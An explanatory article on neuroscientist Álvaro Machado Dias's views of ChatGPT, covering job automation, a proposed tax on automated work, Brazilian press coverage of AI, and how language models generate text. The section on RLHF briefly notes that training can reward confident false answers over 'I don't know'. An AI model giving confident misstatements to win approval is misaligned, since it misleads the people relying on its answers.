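# Álvaro Machado Dias on ChatGPT and the social impact of generative AI

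## Who is Álvaro Machado Dias, and where does the commentary on ChatGPT appear?

Álvaro Machado Dias is a Brazilian neuroscientist at the Federal University of São Paulo (UNIFESP). He studies how people make decisions and is a columnist for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo and the radio network CBN. His work for them overlaps with the spread of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video using patterns learned from large collections of examples. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

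### Research and business roles

*Álvaro Machado Dias*, a biographical entry from the Museu do Amanhã, a science museum in Rio de Janeiro, lists his interests as decision-making, artificial intelligence, technological innovation, blockchain, and the future of work and social relations. Most of the academic posts it lists are in neuroscience and psychiatry. He coordinates research on decision-making and neuromodulation (altering nervous system activity, for instance with electrical or magnetic stimulation) at a clinical neuroscience laboratory in UNIFESP's medical school. The decision-making research draws on neuroeconomics, which combines brain measurements with economic models of choice. He also teaches in the university's business school and its graduate programme in psychiatry.

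He was working with technology for the general public before ChatGPT. FAPESP's *Alvaro Machado Dias*, a profile from São Paulo's state research funder, credits him as co-author of a 2013 installation at Inhotim, an art park in Minas Gerais. The profile calls it the world's first demonstration of "social EEG" (an EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp). He also co-authored Encephalon, a neuroscience installation at the Museu do Amanhã, and was lead scientist at a blockchain project called Rhizom. The profile takes all this from the national Lattes database, where Brazilian researchers enter their own CVs, so the "world's first" claim is probably his own. The museum's entry mentions his interest in artificial intelligence but is undated, so it may have been written before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

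The biographies differ on his rank. Museu do Amanhã lists him as "Professor Associado Livre-Docente", which it translates as associate professor. FAPESP gives "full professor", and so does Rio2C's *Álvaro Machado Dias*, a speaker biography from a conference on creativity and innovation in Rio. Part of the confusion is that livre-docente is a title, not a post. It ranks above the doctorate, and candidates earn it in a public examination. Federal universities have a separate series of posts, in which *associado* is one rank below *titular*, the usual equivalent of "full professor" in English. Either a promotion after the museum wrote its entry or a loose translation would explain the difference.

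Rio2C also lists him as a partner in Instituto Locomotiva, WeMind Innovation Office and MetaHuman. Locomotiva is a research firm that surveys Brazilian consumers and public opinion. Rio2C does not describe MetaHuman.

### The two outlets

Folha and CBN belong to rival media groups. CBN is the news radio network of Grupo Globo, which also publishes the newspaper O Globo. Folha, founded in 1921, had an average paid circulation of about 797,000 copies a day in 2023, nearly all digital. That was roughly twice O Globo's circulation. In 2024 Folha updated its editorial principles to cover artificial intelligence. Its journalists may use AI tools, but a human must review anything meant for publication.

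Two dates place Machado Dias in this setting:

- **2 July 2023.** Machado Dias (2023), in *Metamodernidade está nos permitindo vencer o ceticismo* ("Metamodernity is allowing us to overcome scepticism"), wrote in Folha about metamodernity, a name that some theorists give to the cultural period after postmodernism. The byline describes him as a livre-docente professor at UNIFESP and a partner at Locomotiva and WeMind.
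- **5 June 2024.** Rio2C (2024) listed him in its technology programme, under the heading "New Frontier", as a columnist for both Folha and CBN.

The 2023 column opens with a general account of trends. Machado Dias writes that identifying a trend requires describing it and foreseeing when it will stop being a passing thing and become dominant. Nearly all lasting trends, he writes, first circulate in a niche, then gain strength among influential people willing to translate new ideas for a wider public. The column appeared seven months after ChatGPT's release, but its title and standfirst concern a change in culture and are no basis for crediting him with an opinion about chatbots.

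The biographies confirm that he held both roles by mid-2024. They don't give a starting date or frequency for either role, or mention any particular column, broadcast or book about ChatGPT. They are evidence of where he comments on technology, but not of what he thinks about language models or their social effects.

### How the Brazilian press covers AI

More is known about the newspapers themselves. For *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) collected 134 texts containing the phrase "inteligência artificial" from the January 2024 print editions of Folha and O Globo. They excluded texts that mentioned AI only in passing, such as a report of a remark about the songwriter Chico Buarque that was made at an event on AI. For each of the remaining 104 texts, 52 from each paper, they recorded the genre, newspaper section, occasion for publication,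 sources, theme, and whether AI came across as positive, negative or neutral.

Economics and politics accounted for 65 of the 104 texts. Product launches, regulation and technology were the most frequent narrower subjects, while the environment and climate came up in two texts. Most texts cited one or two sources, and seven cited none. The most common source was a quotation that another outlet had already published. Market analysts and people from companies came next, well ahead of academics, politicians and civil society groups.

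Essenfelder and Ranieri conclude from this that the coverage was superficial, with few viewpoints and little to stimulate debate. Essenfelder and João Canavilhas had reached much the same conclusion in a 2021 study of the Portuguese press, so the problem may not be specific to Brazil. Inferring depth from sources seems fair for news reports, but the inference is weaker for signed columns, where a specialist can argue at length without quoting anyone.

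Tone varied a good deal by subject. Across the sample, 53% of texts were neutral, 25% positive and 22% negative. Economic coverage was mostly positive and linked AI to efficiency and opportunity. Political coverage linked it to disinformation, manipulation and loss of control. Thirteen political texts were negative and none was positive, compared with four negative texts on economics.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
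|---|---|---|---|
| Folha, opinion | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Folha, news and reports | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| O Globo, opinion | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| O Globo, news and reports | 17% | 80% | 3% |

(Where the study gives only two of the three shares, the third here is the remainder.)

The study's opinion category includes signed texts by specialists, so a column by Machado Dias would belong there. Folha's opinion pages were the most critical of the four groups, so a reader of the paper that month would have seen AI presented mainly as a good thing in the news and as a worry in the columns. However, the study does not mention Machado Dias, and an average over many writers is a poor guide to his views.

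The percentages for opinion pieces also rest on very few articles. O Globo's shares fit nine neutral pieces, one positive and one negative, or double those numbers, and Essenfelder and Ranieri report that Folha ran fewer opinion pieces than O Globo. A few different columns could have changed the results. The World Economic Forum in Davos also takes place in January and produces a lot of business news. The article is inconsistent about the share of news and reports in its sample, giving 62.5% in the results and 80% in the discussion. The finding about thin sourcing does not depend on that share and is more reliable. The study covers only print, so it has no bearing on CBN.

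### ChatGPT and how a language model produces an answer

By a common estimate, more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT two months after its release. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Once trained, the model can answer questions, write and hold a conversation. A neural network is, roughly, a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters.

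Suppose the text so far is "A capital do Brasil é" ("The capital of Brazil is"). The software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. This example has only three candidates, with invented scores, to keep the arithmetic short. "Brasília" gets 5, "a" gets 3 (as in "a cidade de Brasília", "the city of Brasília"), and "Rio" gets 1.

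A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here the three powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. "Brasília" therefore has a probability of 86.7%, "a" has 11.7% and "Rio" has 1.6%. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

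The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can control how random it is with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, making "Rio" more than five times as likely as before. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks "Brasília" almost every time.

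If the model does draw "Rio", its next step starts from "A capital do Brasil é Rio". The tokens "de" and "Janeiro" become very likely, and the result is a fluent sentence that has been false since 1960, when the capital moved. This is a simple case of hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, which does not itself look up the answer, although developers now often connect models to a search engine or database. Essenfelder and Ranieri cite a 2023 experiment by Saad and Santos on ChatGPT's texts about COVID-19, which found accurate information and disinformation mixed in a highly misleading way. Saad and Santos attributed this to the underlying technique and concluded that people need to edit such texts actively.

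The scores come from training. The network gets a stretch of real text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and receives a penalty, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. In the example, the penalty is about 0.14 if the real text continued with "Brasília" and about 4.1 if it continued with "Rio". The training software then slightly adjusts all the parameters to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

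Pesquisa FAPESP, the research funder's magazine, reported in June 2023 that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had trained for months on hundreds of gigabytes of books, scientific articles, Wikipedia pages, news and online chat logs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the 110 million of BERT, an earlier language model. Fernando Santos Osório, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, compared the patterns it learned to "a map of human language".

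A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training such a model further. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward, adjusting the chatbot to give answers people would rank highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

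The chatbot still produces its answers one token at a time. The extra training changes the probabilities so that a direct reply to the question becomes the likely continuation. It can also make false answers rarer, but only to the extent that the people ranking the answers notice them. If they prefer a confident mistake to "I don't know", the training rewards the mistake.

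## What does Machado Dias think ChatGPT and similar systems can and cannot do?

In a news report about jobs in May 2023, Machado Dias argued that companies had good reason to automate sophisticated work, even work that seems distinctively human. These are his clearest dated comments on what AI can do, but they don't address whether the software understands the work.

### Sophisticated work

*Brazilian experts discuss impact of AI on job market* (Brum, 2023), a report for the state news agency Agência Brasil, quotes a "neuroscientist Álvaro Machado" without giving a second surname or a university. This is very probably Machado Dias, since the name and profession fit.

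Brum first asked ChatGPT whether it was a threat to workers. The reply was that it was not, and that AI could complement human jobs. This is weak evidence, since it was not based on any special knowledge of what employers will do. Machado Dias did not think the technology was bad in itself, but he expected investors to favour replacing people in more sophisticated jobs because the savings there are larger.

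As an invented example, suppose a program can do half the work of ten analysts who each earn R$20,000 a month, or half the work of ten receptionists who each earn R$2,500. It would save R$100,000 a month in analysts' wages or R$12,500 in receptionists' wages. If the program costs R$15,000 a month to run, it is worth using only for the analysts' work.

The argument is economic and doesn't draw on neuroscience. It leaves out the number of workers, though the same program would save R$125,000 with a hundred receptionists. It also leaves out how hard the software is to build. A big saving attracts investment only if someone can build software that does the job well enough, and in May 2023 that was still a forecast for a lot of professional work.

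The forecast about ability has held up well. Research mathematics is among the most sophisticated kinds of work, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is little evidence for or against the economic half of the argument, because its purpose was not to save on mathematicians' salaries.

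Investors have also funded machines for physical work. BRICS Business Magazine's *Assembly Line for Humanoids* (2026) reports that China's first automated production line for humanoid robots started in Guangdong in March 2026. It makes a robot every 30 minutes and can make 10,000 a year. According to the magazine, companies are still looking for the best business model for commercial production. High salaries may therefore attract automation, but they are not the only thing that does.

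### Doing the work and understanding it

In the same interview, Machado Dias told Brum that automated work should be taxed. He reasoned that although a robot is software and not a person, "from the point of view of production, it's just like a person".

Machado Dias's comparison is qualified as being about production, so it implies very little about minds. A translation program can take a translator's job whether it understands Portuguese or only imitates people who do, and the employer saves the same amount. People could accept the comparison whether they think language models reason or only recombine text. He also described the more sophisticated activities as "apparently" more intrinsically human. He may have meant that they are less distinctively human than they look, but one adverb in a translated quotation is weak evidence for that.

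In his comments to Brum, Machado Dias did not discuss consciousness, creativity or why chatbots make things up, and he did not predict when AI might match people at most tasks. He expects companies to automate well-paid jobs, but he could hold that view whether he thinks human-level AI is close, distant or impossible.

In a March 2025 Folha column about electricity, Machado Dias (2025) predicted that the advance of AI would sharply increase emissions, despite the industry's promise to eliminate them by 2030. He assumed the industry would keep growing, but he made no claim about how capable its models were or would become. The interview and the column cover such different subjects that they give no sign that he changed his mind about what the models can do.

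### How Brazilian researchers first judged ChatGPT

In the March 2023 cover story of the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, Andrade (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had revived debate about the creative potential of language systems and the ethics of using them. The article's examples of what people could request include scripts for romantic comedies and a poem about the football club Palmeiras winning the 1951 Copa Rio, written by the rules of verse in Homer's *Odyssey*.

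Probably no one had written such a poem before, so a competent answer would be new. But the user supplied the odd idea, and the model had learned about football and Homer from other people's writing. Whether the result counts as creative depends on whether creativity requires only a new and fitting product, or also an author with something to express.

The computer scientist Fernando Santos Osório avoided claims about understanding when he told Pesquisa FAPESP that the patterns in GPT-3 were "a mathematical description of the way we write text and programming code". His statement describes what the model learned from, but doesn't settle whether a good enough description of how people write must also capture some of what they know.

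Andrade also explained that the networks behind ChatGPT are inspired by how the human nervous system is organised. The likeness is loose. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses and fires a brief electrical pulse when the combined input is strong enough. A unit in an artificial network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple formula to the total. Training adjusts the weights, somewhat as learning strengthens or weakens synapses.

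The brain differs considerably from a chatbot's neural network. The timing of a neuron's pulses carries information, and chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons behave. A person's brain also keeps changing with experience, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A parameter is closer to a synapse than to a neuron, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are better compared with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses than with its roughly 86 billion neurons.

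Differences in construction are evidence that a model doesn't work like a brain, but they don't settle whether it can solve the same problems.

### Miguel Nicolelis's case against the word "intelligence"

Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist known for his work on connecting brains to machines, draws a much stronger conclusion from the differences. According to the headline of his interview with Folha, published on 9 July 2023, he thinks AI is not intelligence but marketing for exploiting human work. In the interview, he argued that the human mind is the result of millions of years of evolution.

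The joke rests on the argument that brains evolved in animals that had to stay alive in a changing and sometimes hostile world. A football crowd is a similar environment, where a person has to read faces, move through the crush and notice when the mood turns. ChatGPT has never had a body to protect. If intelligence is the capacity that evolved for such situations, fluent text is a poor sign of it.

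Nicolelis had made a more technical case in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), where he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could simulate a human brain. They proposed that loops of nerve fibres produce weak electromagnetic fields, which act on the neurons in turn and help bind their activity together. On this account, the brain computes partly in a continuous, analogue way that a digital computer can't fully reproduce.

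Parts of this rest on neuroscience experiments showing that weak electric fields can influence when neurons fire in animal brain tissue. The further claims, that such fields account for thought and that no computer could capture their effects, are much more speculative. Even if both were true, they would rule out a digital copy of the brain, but not a machine that reaches some of the same results in another way.

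The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a serious problem for Nicolelis's view if "intelligence" means the ability to solve new and hard problems. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years, so the model can't have found the answer in its training text. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nicolelis could reply that by intelligence he means something only a living, evolved creature can have. No proof would count against that claim, but an employer or a student could then learn nothing from it about what the software can do.

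His point about human work is more convincing. Models learn from text that people wrote and from people's rankings of answers. Calling the product "intelligence" can hide how much those people contributed, whether or not the product is capable.

In 2026, Nicolelis still dismissed AI's usefulness. In an August interview, Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he said that the end of AI would make no difference to ordinary people's lives. He called a society increasingly tied to AI "a future without a future" and said that a "marketing of fear" had shaped discussion of the technology. But two months earlier, Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reported his warning that AI's advance without public debate threatened work, education, democracy and national sovereignty.

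Those two positions are compatible, since people could lose little if AI disappeared tomorrow and still lose a lot if it keeps spreading. The claim that ordinary people would notice no difference at all is harder to accept, given how quickly they took up ChatGPT. Many presumably found some use for it, even if they could manage without it.

Nicolelis and Machado Dias differ most clearly on this point. The case for taxing automated work depends on software doing a good deal of the work that people now do, so Machado Dias has to take its usefulness seriously. Nicolelis can fear for workers without conceding that the software is useful, because an employer may replace people with something worse if it is cheap enough. Nicolelis also has a definite answer to whether the models think, while Machado Dias's argument about jobs doesn't depend on one.

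Machado Dias and Nicolelis agree more on who should benefit. Machado Dias wanted revenue from his proposed tax to help redistribute income, and Nicolelis objects to companies exploiting human work. Both have criticised plans for data centres in Brazil. Machado Dias warned in 2025 that subsidies meant to attract data centres could enrich opportunistic businesspeople, and argued that the country had much better ways to develop its technology.

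## What does Machado Dias expect generative AI to do to communication, trust and society in Brazil?

Machado Dias's clearest prediction about AI and society, made in May 2023, is that companies would automate well-paid jobs. In his Folha column of 2 July 2023, he discussed why many Brazilians had stopped trusting newspapers and scientists, and predicted that this distrust would pass. The column doesn't mention chatbots, and neither it nor the May interview deals with schools, deepfakes or people who grow attached to chatbots.

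### Trust and communication

In the column, Machado Dias puts part of the blame for distrust on postmodernism, a movement in philosophy and the arts that rejected universal truths and grand theories of history. One of his main examples is the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who, as Machado Dias reads him, held that all ways of producing knowledge are equally valid except the grand theories of the modern period, which he condemned. Machado Dias thinks this attitude spread well beyond universities. In his view, people came to treat an expert's statement as one more point of view, and many now give an Instagram post the same weight as an editorial in a major newspaper.

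He describes two further effects. Once people saw science as a servant of the powerful, it was easy to convince the unwary during the pandemic that vaccines could be a means of control. Politicians could also unite people around shared dislikes. He writes that Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, and the relatives who handled his marketing offered no programme or debate, but sorted people into WhatsApp groups by what they rejected. Machado Dias credits this technique to the American strategist Steve Bannon, and argues that it would have been impossible if people had wanted more than something to reject.

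Machado Dias describes WhatsApp politics more convincingly than he explains it. Few people in those groups have probably read Lyotard, and he doesn't show how the ideas reached them. There are simpler explanations. Many Brazilian phone plans let customers use WhatsApp without using up their data, so they could read a forwarded claim for free but had to pay for the data to read the newspaper article correcting it. Instagram shows a friend's post and a newspaper's post in the same format. Vaccine scepticism also had limits, since roughly four in five Brazilians completed the initial course of COVID-19 vaccination.

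Machado Dias expected the distrust to fade. He had noticed a general weariness with irony, obscure theories and rejection for its own sake. He also saw more sincere art, more intellectual work about the future, and wider acceptance of the climate threat. He called the new period metamodernity. His evidence for the weariness is what he and unnamed others have observed. He cites no survey, although he is a partner in Instituto Locomotiva, which conducts surveys. The signs he lists are also only loosely related to everyday trust, since artists can become more sincere without anyone believing newspapers more.

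The column also contains a general theory of how innovations change a society. Machado Dias thinks a trend's connections with the other big changes of its period matter more to its survival than whether it meets a need and people keep working to improve and spread it. The latter is the usual account of innovation, which he associates with the research firm Gartner and finds unsatisfactory. The connected changes form a shared outlook, which then influences what else people accept. In the early twentieth century, for instance, people saw the aeroplane and the radio as connecting the whole world, which fitted a wider belief in unifying principles.

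If he is right, the effect of chatbots on trust depends heavily on what people believed before they started using them. Someone who already gives a post and an editorial equal weight has little reason to give a chatbot's answer less, or to check it when it is false. The theory is hard to test, however, because once a technology has succeeded, people can nearly always find connections between it and other changes of the time.

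Language models could also reduce the labor the WhatsApp technique requires, though Machado Dias doesn't make this point in the column. A campaign with 200 groups once needed people to write a version of its message for each, but one person with a chatbot can now produce all 200 in an afternoon.

In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated images and sound. Those rules apply to a forged video of a candidate, but they do little about a written message that plays on one group's dislikes, which is closer to what Machado Dias described.

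### Jobs

Machado Dias based his forecast about well-paid jobs on what employers would save. Edison Spina, an engineer whom Brum interviewed for the same report, reached a similar conclusion from the history of automation. Machines first replaced factory workers who tightened screws, then people higher up the hierarchy. Spina thought they were now reaching managers, whose jobs would suffer most.

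Later Brazilian research partly supports them. Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2026), writing for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, compare conflicting accounts of whether AI replaces workers or complements them. They warn that better-qualified workers may be among the worst affected.

In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, an early study published by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, Duque estimates that generative AI affects 30 million Brazilian workers, or roughly three in ten. The effects are concentrated among people aged 18 to 29, whose employment and income have fallen. Duque attributes this to AI taking over tasks in entry-level jobs.

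Machado Dias could still be right if many of these entry-level jobs are in well-paid professions, although this evidence seems to count against him because entry-level jobs pay less than senior ones. For example, a law firm might use a model to search case law and draft contracts, which its junior lawyers used to do, and keep the partners who check the results. The firm would then have automated sophisticated work, but the lawyers it replaced would be its lowest-paid.

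Even so, the example shows a gap in Machado Dias's argument. Potential savings matter only for work that a company is willing to hand over. A partner's time costs more per hour than a junior's, so on savings alone the firm should replace its partners first. It doesn't because it still needs someone to check the drafts and answer to clients.

Jobs affected by AI will also not necessarily disappear. *Inteligência artificial, automação do trabalho, empregabilidade e previdência social* (Lopes, Queiroz and colleagues, 2026), a longer study for the Chamber, discusses a well-known 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Critics replied that the method exaggerated the risk by treating each occupation as a single unit. More recent research looks at separate tasks and suggests that AI will change many occupations without eliminating them.

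Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in a department of ten people. The company can produce more with all ten, or the same amount with six. Its choice depends largely on whether it can sell the extra output. The task-based research is less reassuring as AI improves. When AI can do 90% of the work, one person can produce the original amount, and the company would need ten times the demand to keep all ten busy.

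### A tax on automated work

Machado Dias justified his proposed tax by comparing software with a worker. He told Brum that a person who does a job pays tax but a robot that does similar work doesn't, so the robot "must pay tax" to fund income redistribution. He gave no rate and didn't say whether the company using the software or the one selling it would pay. Congress would have to pass a law to create such a tax.

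In a simplified example, a company has ten employees who each earn R$5,000 a month. The standard employer's social security contribution in Brazil is 20% of wages, so the team costs R$60,000 a month, including R$10,000 in contributions. If software could do all their work, the government might charge the company R$10,000 a month for using it, to match those contributions.

| Monthly price of the software | Company's saving without the tax | Company's saving with the tax |
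|---|---|---|
| R$30,000 | R$30,000 | R$20,000 |
| R$55,000 | R$5,000 | −R$5,000 |

If the software costs R$30,000, the company replaces its staff with or without the tax, and the tax gives the public a share of the saving. At R$55,000, the software costs more than the wages it replaces. The company would still gain by switching if there were no tax, but only because it would stop paying contributions. The tax removes that gain, so the company keeps its staff. This is a good reason to tax software and people alike, because otherwise the tax system can reward companies for replacing people with something more expensive.

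However, Machado Dias overstated when he said that the robot pays nothing. A company that saves money makes more profit, and large Brazilian companies pay about 34% tax on profits. That tax is R$10,200 on the R$30,000 saving, slightly more than the lost employer contributions, but only R$1,700 on the R$5,000 saving. In both cases the state also loses the employees' own contributions and any income tax they paid.

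Automated work is also hard to define. The tax authority could count the ten people in the example, but a new company that uses software from the start has no former employees to count. Spreadsheets do work that clerks used to do, but few people would want to tax them as workers. If AI takes over some tasks in many jobs, there may be no particular person whose taxes the software should match. A higher tax on profits would avoid these problems, but it would fall equally on companies that had automated nothing.

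Brazil's pension system may need the money first. It depends on contributions from wages, and Lopes and colleagues warn that automation could upset its finances by reducing formal employment. In the example, the government can use the R$10,000 to replace the missing contributions or to help people on low incomes. To do both in full, it would have to charge more than the employer used to contribute. A high enough tax would favour people over software rather than treat them alike.

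The comparison also works less well for much of Brazil's workforce. Nearly four in ten workers have informal jobs, and many of them pay no social security contributions. If software replaces them, the pension system loses little revenue, although they may need help more than anyone.

The revenue available to redistribute depends on how much AI adds to the economy. Lopes and colleagues note that overall productivity figures have remained modest despite high expectations. They give four possible reasons: the expectations were excessive, the statistics miss some of the gains, a few companies or people capture most of them, or businesses need time to adapt. Machado Dias has a stronger case for redistribution if a few are capturing the gains, but much of the revenue would come later if businesses are only slow to adapt.

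Spina put more of the responsibility on workers. He told Brum that knowing how to use AI would become a mandatory skill, and that people who couldn't be bothered to learn would probably lose their jobs. This is sensible advice for one person competing with others, but if a department needs six people instead of ten, training all ten still leaves four without a job there. Machado Dias's tax could provide some income for those four.

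Machado Dias also wanted a wider debate about how people should use the technology. On 3 May 2023, the day after Brum's report appeared, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and Lopes and colleagues wrote in their 2026 study that Congress was still discussing it. They prefer the bill to the European Union's AI Act, which they consider narrower and more technical, because the bill has explicit measures to protect jobs, encourage training and ensure ethical governance.

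They don't list a tax on automated work among the bill's measures, and the emphasis on training is closer to Spina's answer. Elsewhere in the study, though, they call for more effective ways to redistribute the gains from AI, as Machado Dias did in 2023.
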